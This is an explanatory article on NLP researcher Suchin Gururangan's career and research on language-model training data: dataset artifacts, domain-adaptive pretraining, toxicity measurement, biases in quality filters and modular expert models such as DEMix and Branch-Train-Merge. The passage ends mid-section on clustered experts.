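# Suchin Gururangan: career and research on the training data of language models

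## Who is Suchin Gururangan, and how did he come to language research?

Suchin Gururangan is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. He earned a master's degree in 2018 and a PhD in 2024, both at the University of Washington in Seattle. Between the degrees he worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research laboratory in the same city, and after the PhD he joined Meta as a research scientist. Most of his work is about the text that language models learn from and the people who choose it. In his dissertation, *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models* (2024), he argued that many limitations of these models, including their cost and legal risk, come from treating training text as a single, centrally controlled mass.

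A few terms recur throughout this work. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, most current models learn to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, called a *corpus*. A modern corpus runs to trillions of tokens, according to *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, a University of Washington thesis. A *domain* is a body of text that shares a source, topic or style, such as medical papers or product reviews. Developers often *fine-tune* a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text held back from its training. It is the exponential of the average negative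 log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### From Chicago to computational linguistics

Gururangan's interest in research began with a summer internship in high school. He pursued it in a neuroscience lab at the University of Chicago, according to *Data science and decentralization*, a University of Washington profile from his time as a PhD student. He finished his mathematics degree at Chicago in 2014, according to an alumni entry in AI2's *Allen AI Predoctoral Young Investigators*.

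After graduating, he left research for a few years. He moved to the Boston area and worked in venture capital, then in cybersecurity. He later moved to Seattle for a job at a startup, which folded. By then most deadlines for graduate school had passed. He applied to the University of Washington's master's programme in computational linguistics "on a whim", as he told the university, and planned to return to industry afterwards. Instead he joined the research group of Noah A. Smith, an NLP professor there, and stayed in research.

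### The annotation artifacts study

His first paper, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, appeared in March 2018, the year of his master's. He wrote it with Swabha Swayamdipta, who contributed equally and was also a doctoral student of Smith's, and four others. They studied a task on which computers seemed to be doing well and found that much of the success had little to do with the task.

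In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). Crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, wrote the hypotheses for the two large datasets of the time, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI. Each worker saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that the woman is selling sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

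People who write many such sentences quickly may fall into habits that reveal the label. To test this, the team trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone, using the words and pairs of adjacent words in each one. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, a classifier given only one should do little better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, that baseline is 34.3% accurate, and fastText reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from other genres, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results, so the effect was not specific to fastText.

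The team then looked for the clues by computing the pointwise mutual information of every word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones tended to add details that the premise didn't specify, with words like "tall" and "sad" or a clause giving a reason. Some of these patterns probably came from the SNLI instructions, which used two dogs running through a field as an example. The sample answers had "animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for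 neutral, and workers seem to have copied the pattern. No single word was very frequent, which suggests that workers used many different shortcuts.

The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Some workers apparently just deleted words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

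To find out what this meant for the published scores, the team split each test set into an Easy part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard part, which it had misclassified. They retrained three of the best NLI systems at the time, DAM, ESIM and DIIN, and scored them on both parts. The MultiNLI figures below are for the genres that also appear in the training data.

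| System | SNLI, all | SNLI, Hard | SNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 85.3% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% | 59.3% | 86.2% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 77.0% | 64.1% | 87.6% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress and that NLI remained an open problem. Their results support the first claim well, since Hard examples make up a third of the SNLI test set but account for about two thirds of DAM's errors. The Hard scores are a less reliable measure of the systems' true ability. By construction, the wording of each Hard example points to the wrong label, so a system that gives any weight to wording loses points there, even where that weight is sensible. All three systems still got around 70% of the Hard SNLI examples right, about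 twice what blind guessing would give, so they were making some use of the premise.

Removing the Easy examples would not have fixed the data. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, would make "no" a clue for the other two labels. Easy examples also contain real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Because the individual examples were correct but the patterns were unevenly distributed across labels, the team preferred to balance those patterns and suggested varying the instructions to workers.

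Other groups found the same clues at about the same time, and a small body of work on removing them followed. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) presents a training method, tested on DIIN, that offsets the clues without extra data. Five years after the original study, Bhullar (2023) was still working on the problem in SNLI in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, using ELECTRA Small, a pretrained model newer than the systems in the table.

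### At the Allen Institute for AI

After his master's, Gururangan became a predoctoral young investigator at AI2, a post of one to three years for people preparing for a PhD. His time there falls between 2018 and about 2020. He published a paper from AI2 in June 2019, and that year GeekWire listed him as a member of the AI2 team that won a New York University competition on identifying which datasets researchers use. His university's profile of him, from late 2022, describes him as a third-year PhD student, so he probably started the doctorate around 2020.

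The June 2019 paper was about pretraining for people without much money. Large pretrained models such as ELMo and BERT had just transformed the field, but training one took hundreds of hours on several graphics processors (GPUs) and more text than many languages have. Gururangan, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Pretraining for Semi-supervised Text Classification*, proposed a small alternative called VAMPIRE. It ignores word order. A neural network compresses the word counts of a document, *x*, into a short vector, *z*, and a second network tries to reproduce the counts from that vector. Training maximises

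E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)].

The first term is high when the reconstruction is good. The second is a penalty that grows as the network's distribution over vectors, q, moves away from a standard bell curve, p. A further step turns the vector into proportions, which can be read as a mixture of topics. In film reviews, one topic included the words "zombie", "dracula" and "gore". After this stage, the network's internal states become additional inputs to an ordinary classifier, which learns from the available labelled documents.

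Trained on only 200 labelled film reviews, a classifier using VAMPIRE got 82.2% right. Without pretraining it got 68.5%, and the next best low-compute method reached 74.5%. With 10,000 labelled reviews, the classifier scored 87.1% with or without VAMPIRE. Pretraining VAMPIRE took 7 minutes on a GPU or 22 on a CPU, while ELMo, trained on the same reviews, took more than 12.5 hours.

BERT fine-tuned to the domain beat VAMPIRE in every setting but one. Used off the shelf, though, ELMo and BERT did surprisingly badly, and on film reviews and hate speech an ELMo trained only on text from the domain did far better than the standard version, which was trained on a much larger general corpus. These last results mattered more for Gururangan's later work, and in 2020 he devoted a study to the value of text from the right domain.

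His other 2019 paper was also about how far published scores can be trusted. Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, keep the one that does best on a validation set (data held back for choosing between versions) and report its score on a test set. A laboratory that can run a thousand attempts will tend to beat one that can run ten, even with the same model. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score from *n* attempts, for every *n* up to the number actually made.

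The calculation needs no further experiments, provided the settings were drawn at random. Let F(v) be the share of recorded validation scores at or below v. The chance that *n* independent attempts all score v or less is F(v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v gives the chance that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is the average of the distinct recorded scores, weighted by these chances.

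The results of several comparisons depended on the budget. In a test on sorting film reviews by sentiment, logistic regression beat a neural network for anyone with fewer than 10 attempts, but the network did better with more. One published recommendation on how to use ELMo held for budgets between about 6 hours and a day but failed at 10 days. Matching the reported score of a well-known question-answering model took an estimated 18 days of GPU time, a figure its creators had not given. Dodge and colleagues also wrote a checklist of what to report and checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading NLP conference, against it. None covered every item. While 74% included at least some of their best settings, only 10% included the number of settings tried.

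In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that the estimator is biased and tends to come out too low. This happens because the formula allows the same recorded score to be drawn more than once, so some of the imagined draws miss the best one. They derived an unbiased version. In 2021, the five original authors compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one varied most from sample to sample, while the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The bias therefore seems to have been worth accepting for choosing between models.

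### The doctorate, and the people he worked with

Gururangan returned to the University of Washington for his PhD, advised by Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer. Zettlemoyer is a professor there and, according to his university page, also a senior research director at Meta. Smith co-wrote all three papers above and many later ones. Zettlemoyer was a co-author from 2021, mostly on papers about building models from separately trained parts. In his spring 2026 lecture slides, *Rethinking Pretraining*, Zettlemoyer still listed Gururangan among the leaders of the projects behind the lecture, under the claim that "pretraining is all about the data".

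Suchin Gururangan's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows how long some of his collaborations lasted. Dallas Card worked with him on VAMPIRE, "Show Your Work" and a 2022 study of whose writing counts as high quality. Jesse Dodge led "Show Your Work" and co-authored a 2024 study of how data filters treat different kinds of website. Swayamdipta joined him again for the 2020 paper on domains, along with Ana Marasović. Samuel Gehman led the work on RealToxicityPrompts (2020), a set of 100,000 prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text, and Maarten Sap and Yejin Choi also contributed. Mike Lewis and Margaret Li collaborated with him on the work on separately trained parts, and Li led one of the main papers. He worked with Sewon Min on keeping legally risky text apart from the rest of a model, and with Mitchell Wortsman on fine-tuning across machines that do not communicate.

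During his PhD, Gururangan won a Bloomberg Data Science Ph.D. Fellowship for 2022–2023. Bloomberg, the financial news and data company, started the programme in 2018. According to its call for applications, the fellowship funds students for up to three years and has them spend 14 weeks at the company each summer. For his internship, Gururangan planned to build language models that keep up with incoming news, and to find ways to protect privacy when part of a model specialises in sensitive financial documents. He told the University of Washington that updating existing models with new information was "a really hard problem", especially for bigger models.

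## What did he find about the text that language models learn from?

The VAMPIRE experiments had suggested that a model trained on text from the right domain could beat one trained on a much larger amount of general text. But by 2020, general models were trained on so many sources that this advantage might have disappeared. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained to fill in hidden words in 160 GB of encyclopaedia articles, news, books and web pages.

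### Adapting a model to a domain or a task

The team chose four domains (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews) and two classification tasks in each. They compared two kinds of *adaptive pretraining*, which means further pretraining an existing model on text from the domain or task it will be used for. To adapt RoBERTa to a domain, they trained it for one pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens of the domain's text. To adapt it to a task, they trained it for 100 passes over the task's training examples, without the labels. As a control, they also adapted it to an unrelated domain, such as news for the computer science tasks, to check whether more text of any kind would help.

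The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Task | RoBERTa | Unrelated domain | Own domain | Own task | Domain, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and proteins (biomedical) | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Sentence roles in abstracts (biomedical) | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
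| Reasons for citations (computer science) | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations between terms (computer science) | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Partisan articles (news) | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Article topics (news) | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness (reviews) | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Film reviews (reviews) | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

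Adapting RoBERTa to a task's own domain helped on seven of the eight tasks. It helped most in computer science, whose vocabulary was very different from that of RoBERTa's original corpus. Adapting it to an unrelated domain lowered the score on five tasks, so the gains came from the kind of text and not just the amount. The consistency across tasks is better evidence than any single result, because some of the largest differences are uncertain. The partisanship test, for example, has only 65 articles, so each one changes accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

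Adapting a model to a task took much less computing than adapting it to a whole domain. For a version of the medical abstracts task with only 500 labelled examples, it used 80 KB of text instead of 47 GB and ran nearly 60 times faster. But a model adapted to one task generally did worse on the other task in the same domain than a model adapted to that task directly. For people with little computing power, the team used VAMPIRE to find the sentences in the domain most similar to each task example. After adapting to 500 of these sentences per example, RoBERTa scored 75.5 on the citation task, about the same as after adapting to the whole domain.

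### Toxic text in the output and in the corpus

If further pretraining can move a model towards a subject, it might also move it away from abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how much toxic text models produced, then tested this idea. They took their prompts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, built from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They then selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. They counted text with a score of at least 0.5 as toxic.

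Five models each continued every prompt 25 times. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the harmless prompts, and the other models did so for 44% to 60% of them. For toxic prompts, the range was 82% to 90%.

These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts. If every attempt carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 attempts would mean a risk of just under 3% for each. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves used as prompts were. At least a third of the harmless prompts must therefore have come from toxic sentences.

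Further pretraining on non-toxic web text cut GPT-2's toxicity rate on harmless prompts from 48% to 23%, while blocking a list of swearwords and slurs cut it only to 43%. One method that adjusts the model's internal states as it writes reached 17%, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Further pretraining on toxic text raised the rate to 77%, direct evidence that training text can cause toxic output.

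Gehman and colleagues then examined GPT-2's training data and found that about 4.3% of the documents were toxic by their measure. This was twice the share in OpenWebText, although OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. By matching documents across the two corpora, they traced at least 40,000 of GPT-2's documents to links on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 to r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. Developers later ran the prompts on their own models, as Google did for the large model described in *GLaM* (2021).

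Deleting the text that Perspective API flags as toxic could also remove the writing of Black authors from a corpus, because the tool tends to overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of text that mentions minority identities. Gururangan's next study of training data examined this kind of side effect in a filter meant to select for quality.

### How GPT-3's quality filter worked

Most of the text for GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages full of boilerplate, spam and stray code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI cleaned it. OpenAI trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model that weighs the words in a document, to distinguish a "good" set of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier then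 gave each new document a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled the good set.

OpenAI did not use a simple cut-off. For each document, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape 9 and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. In the version of the distribution that the program used, the chance of drawing a number greater than *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives

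P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

A document with a score of 0.9 therefore had a 42% chance of staying in, since 1.1⁻⁹ is about 0.42. At 0.5 the chance was 2.6%, at 0.2 it was 0.5%, and at 0 it was 0.2%. The designers wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also a few unusual ones. They chose 9 so that the surviving documents' scores would be distributed like those of the Reddit-linked pages. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the share discarded at about 98.7%.

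### Whose writing scored well?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) asked whose writing such a quality filter excludes. They rebuilt OpenAI's filter from the company's description, training it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, treated as high quality, from the same amount of Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter correctly classified 92% of documents not used in training.

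Web pages rarely carry information about their authors, so the team turned to US high school newspapers, which offered one kind of writing from many known places. They collected articles from school sites that shared a WordPress template and kept 910,000, published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools. They used each school's ZIP code to look up local home values and the share of adults with a degree. They took the share of people living in rural areas from county data, and each school's size and type from a federal database.

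An article's subject and style strongly affected its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and pronouns held constant. Sports pieces scored 25 points higher than food pieces. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5. One interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, which would have given it about one chance in 500 of being kept under OpenAI's rule. A news report on Colin Kaepernick's Nike campaign scored 0.99, which would have given it a 91% chance.

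The team then averaged the scores for each school and used regression to estimate the contribution of each local factor with the others held constant. They had complete enough data for 968 schools. A one-point rise in a school's average score went with any of the following:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
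- a doubling of home values
- roughly a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is small, but they add up. The regression predicts an average score about 13 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 than for a school of the same size and type in a fully rural county where those figures are 15% and $100,000. Because OpenAI's rule is so steep, raising a document's score by that much, from 0.20 to 0.33, makes it about twice as likely to be kept.

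The evidence for wealth is weaker than the evidence for education. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school to the regression, home values were no longer significant. When they added the Republican share of the 2016 vote instead, neither home values nor rural location was significant. Local education and school size remained significant in both versions. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which wealth alone does not explain. The factors in the main regression explained 14% of the variation between schools.

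A correlation of this kind can show that applying the filter to these newspapers would remove more of the writing from less educated areas, but not why. The classifier used only the words in the articles, and schools in different places may cover different subjects or publish longer articles. Averages for a ZIP code also do not describe the students who wrote the articles, and the schools were not a random sample, since all of them had chosen the same website template. Because the team did not train a language model on the filtered text, they could not measure whether the loss would make a model worse for anyone.

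### Comparing the filter with other standards

The study also compared the filter's scores with three other ideas of good writing, starting with factual reliability. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar distributions of scores, and the sample of more than 17,000 articles was big enough that a large difference would probably have shown up. A false story that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

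The second comparison used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12), and the essay question affected them far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. OpenAI's rule would be about 50 times as likely to keep an essay scoring 0.74 as one scoring 0.05. Finally, among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than a collection of self-published novels.

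The filter's failure on these tests shows that "quality" was a misleading name for what it measured, which was resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. The failure does not make it a bad filter for its purpose, because OpenAI had not designed it to mark essays or check facts. Gururangan and colleagues used a term from sociolinguistics, *language ideology*, for the often unspoken beliefs that make some kinds of language seem better than others. They argued that nobody can build a corpus without adopting a language ideology, so developers should document and justify their choices.

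In the University of Washington profile of late 2022, Gururangan said that "only a few people have the power to select that data", and that they "have their own ideologies about what makes good text". He linked this to his work on building models from separately trained experts, which would let more people decide what a model learns.

### Ten filters on the wider web

The 2022 study tested one filter on school newspapers, a narrow genre. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues extended the question to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. From these pages they extracted each site's subject and location, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation and, for individuals, their occupation. They then scored another page from each site with ten filters. Six assessed quality, including four classifiers built with the 2022 code, and four detected English.

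For most of the filters, they tested which pages a developer would keep by taking only the top 10%, and which the developer would lose by removing the bottom 10%. A filter that ignored occupation would keep about 10% of each group's pages in the first test and remove about 10% in the second. When the filter used a set of good text like GPT-3's, the first test kept 37% of game developers' pages, and the second removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Hand-written rules also had strong effects. One well-known set, written for a model called Gopher, removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from legal ones.

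One of the English detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and in others the detector mistook local names for foreign text.

Individuals scored better than organisations on every filter, although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. They found no significant link between a country's GDP and its scores, and only a small one between an occupation's prestige and its scores. For the quality classifiers, a site's subject usually mattered more than its location or type of owner. This suggests that much of the social effect is indirect, because different people write about different things. Lucy and colleagues also pointed out that removal is not always a harm, since some authors would rather not have their work in a training corpus.

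### Why developers filter anyway

In the same year, Gururangan was one of 59 co-authors of *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which made a strong case for learned filters. Earlier comparisons had often changed the model and the data together, so nobody could be sure which had helped. *DataComp-LM* set up a contest that fixes the training method and lets only the data vary. Participants choose documents from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, train a standard model on them and test it on 53 tasks.

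In its experiments, the team averaged each model's scores over 22 of the tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text cleaned by rules alone scored 27.5. Adding fastText, the simple classifier from the annotation artifacts study, raised the score to 30.2, higher than any other method they tried. For a larger model, keeping only the top 10% of documents worked best. The resulting corpus had 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus and some code and mathematics scored 64% on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. That was 6.6 points higher than the previous best model trained on public data, with 40% less computation.

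These results are compatible with the earlier ones because *DataComp-LM* measured how well a model does on benchmarks, while the two studies of filters measured whose pages get removed. A filter can raise a model's score on exam questions while removing a third of home inspectors' pages, particularly if few of the questions depend on what home inspectors know. Li and colleagues listed fairness, safety and languages other than English as areas for further work.

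One of their experiments even supports the 2022 argument. When they trained the filter on a good set like GPT-3's, the larger model scored 37.5. When they instead used examples of instructions and answers, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the score rose to 41.0. So Wikipedia and books were not the best standard even for benchmarks, and the right choice of text depended on what the model was for. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, had deliberately used only rules, not learned filters, to judge quality.

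### Where the question stands

Later work tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They then copied only the mix produced by FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for their educational value. That mix alone gave up to 84% of the filter's improvement. Copying the mix from the *DataComp-LM* filter worked considerably worse than using the filter itself, so that filter must have been picking up something else about the documents.

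Wettig and colleagues got their best results by setting the mix first and then filtering within each topic and format. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, this raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 54.2% to 56.2%. Accuracy with no quality filter was 51.6%. The method also makes part of the choice visible, because the developer has to state how much of each kind of text to include. Wettig and colleagues designed their mix to raise benchmark scores, but someone with other aims could choose a different one.

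More radically, filtering may be a way of saving money. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of many sizes on small random samples of the *DataComp-LM* pool, with and without five common filters. The smallest models did better with filtering. From 330 million parameters upwards, models that went through the smallest sample enough times did best with no filter, even though they were tested on predicting text from filtered or synthetic corpora. This is probably because larger models have enough capacity to learn from poor text without it interfering with what they learn from the rest.

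Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter would beat the filter they tested only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the pool. Filtering still helps with ordinary amounts of computation. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than versions trained on a random selection.

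## How did his PhD propose to build a language model from separate parts?

In his 2024 dissertation, Gururangan argued against relying on a single corpus. No corpus can cover every use of a language model, he reasoned, so people need to be able to adapt models to other kinds of text. He criticised *dense* models, in which training updates every parameter on all the data, and blamed this treatment of data for cost, legal risk and harmful behaviour. He proposed a model made of *experts*, each trained on a single domain, which people could add or remove after training.

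In his 2026 lecture, Zettlemoyer still uses four of Gururangan's papers to argue against dense training. He uses the quality filter study to argue that common domains crowd out rare ones, and the adaptive pretraining study to argue that dense models forget old text as they learn new text. He uses RealToxicityPrompts to illustrate the difficulty of removing unwanted text after training, and a paper on fine-tuning across machines that do not communicate to illustrate the overhead of keeping thousands of processors synchronized. These papers describe problems with dense models, but they do not show that separate experts would solve them. Gururangan tested whether they would in experiments from 2021 to 2023.

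### DEMix: separate layers for each domain

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token on its own. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues replaced every feedforward layer with eight parallel ones, one for each domain in their corpus. The domains were newswire, news articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. During training, each document passed only through the feedforward layers for its domain, while all domains shared the attention layers. The largest version had 7 billion parameters, but each document used only about 1.3 billion of them, so training it took about as much computation as training a standard model with 1.3 billion parameters.

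New text often has no domain label, so the team had the model estimate how likely the text was to come from each domain, and mixed the experts in those proportions. This worked best when the model first made the estimate on about 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text.

The gain in perplexity shrank as the models grew. On the training domains, the smallest DEMix model scored 17.8, compared with 19.9 for a dense model trained on equal amounts of each domain. The largest DEMix model scored 13.4, compared with 13.6 for the balanced dense model. A dense model given a domain label before each passage also scored 13.4. On eight new domains, including tweets and code, the largest DEMix model scored 17.0 and the balanced dense model 17.1. At that size, the main reason to use DEMix was its flexibility.

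To add a domain, the team copied the most relevant expert and trained only the copy, for at most an hour on eight GPUs. Adding an expert for each of the eight new domains lowered the largest model's perplexity on them from 17.0 to 12.5, and its perplexity on the original domains stayed at 13.4. A dense model got steadily worse on its old domains as it was adapted to a new one.

Gururangan and colleagues could not guarantee that removing a domain's expert made the model forget that domain's text, because the shared attention layers had learned from every domain. But in the smallest model, switching off the expert raised perplexity on its domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on that domain.

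### Branch-Train-Merge: separate models

The next design had no shared layers. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, made each expert a complete language model. Margaret Li and Gururangan led the work jointly. The method has four steps:

1. Train one *seed* model on a mixture of text.
2. Make a copy of it for each domain.
3. Train each copy on its own domain, with no communication between copies.
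4. Add the finished experts to a collection. To cover more domains later, start each new expert from a weighted average of the existing experts' parameters.

To predict the next token, the collection averages the experts' predictions, weighting each by the probability that the text so far belongs to its domain:

P(next token | text) = Σⱼ P(next token | text, domain j) · P(domain j | text).

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

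P(domain j | text) = P(text | domain j) · P(domain j) / Σₖ P(text | domain k) · P(domain k).

Suppose a collection has a legal expert and a medical expert, and both domains are equally likely at the start. If the legal expert gives the text so far a probability of 0.02 and the medical expert gives it 0.08, their weights are 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 and 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. If the legal expert gives "patient" a probability of 0.1 as the next word and the medical expert gives it 0.4, the collection gives it 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34.

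The team compared the three designs on the DEMix corpus, training each for the same number of updates. The perplexities below are averages over the eight training domains and the eight new ones.

| Size of the dense model or of each expert | Dense | DEMix | Branch-Train-Merge | Total parameters, Branch-Train-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 20.8 | 19.8 | 1 billion |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 2.8 billion |
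| 750 million | 17.0 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 6 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 10.4 billion |

The gain depended on the experts specialising, not just on the extra parameters. When the team trained eight of the largest models on random portions of the same data, the collection scored 18.9, worse than a single dense model.

Separate training was also faster and easier to schedule. At the largest size, the experts completed updates 33% faster than the dense model. Training the experts never required more than 16 GPUs at once, while the dense model needed 128, more than many university groups can get.

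In a larger test, the team trained 64 experts of 350 million parameters each, in four rounds, on text from 64 domains. Together, the experts performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same domains. Training them took 2,565 GPU-hours, compared with 6,144 for the dense model, a ratio that Li and colleagues rounded to 2.5.

### What the experts still share, and what they cost to run

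The experts are not fully independent, because they need a common seed. Without one, the largest collection's perplexity rose from 14.6 to 15.6, with most of the increase on new domains. The seed mattered even more when the team averaged the experts' parameters to make a single model. When the experts started from the same random parameters, with no seed training, the averaged models had perplexities in the thousands.

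The seed does not have to be good at the final task. At the smallest size, a collection whose seed was trained only on JavaScript code scored 22.0, slightly better than the dense model's 22.7 (lower is better). With a seed trained on all eight domains, the collection scored 20.0. Someone therefore has to train and distribute a common starting model, but its training text can be quite different from the experts'.

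The choice of seed also limits what people can remove, because deleting an expert guarantees that its domain has no further influence only if the seed never saw that domain. Even then, people can delete only whole sources, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that toxic language is hard to find using broad source labels. If it is scattered across many domains, as RealToxicityPrompts found in general web text, deleting one expert will not remove it. These experiments offer less direct evidence on harmful behaviour than on the other two problems in Gururangan's dissertation.

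The method also needs more memory. The 64 experts have 22.4 billion parameters in total, about 17 times as many as the dense model they matched. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 45 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for the dense model. Running only the eight most relevant experts barely changed perplexity, but a service that receives all kinds of text would still have to store all 64.

Averaging the experts into one model avoids this drawback and keeps part of the benefit. With eight of the largest experts, the averaged model scored 13.4 on the training domains, between 13.0 for the full collection and 14.2 for the dense model. However, the team had to choose the weights separately for each target domain, so no single averaged model worked well on all of them. An average with equal weights scored 18.0, worse than the dense model.

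### Finding the domains by clustering

Branch-Train-Merge requires each document's source, which many web corpora do not record. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023), Gururangan, Li and colleagues found domains automatically. They represented each document by its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. They then grouped similar documents with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, choosing the number of groups and constraining them to be about equal in size. In a corpus of web pages, one group's typical words included "game", "team" and "season", and another's included "food", "recipe" and "wine".

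The team trained a copy of OPT, an openly available model from Meta, on each group. To make a prediction, the system measures the distance *d* between the current text and each centre, and weights each expert in proportion to

exp(−d² / T).

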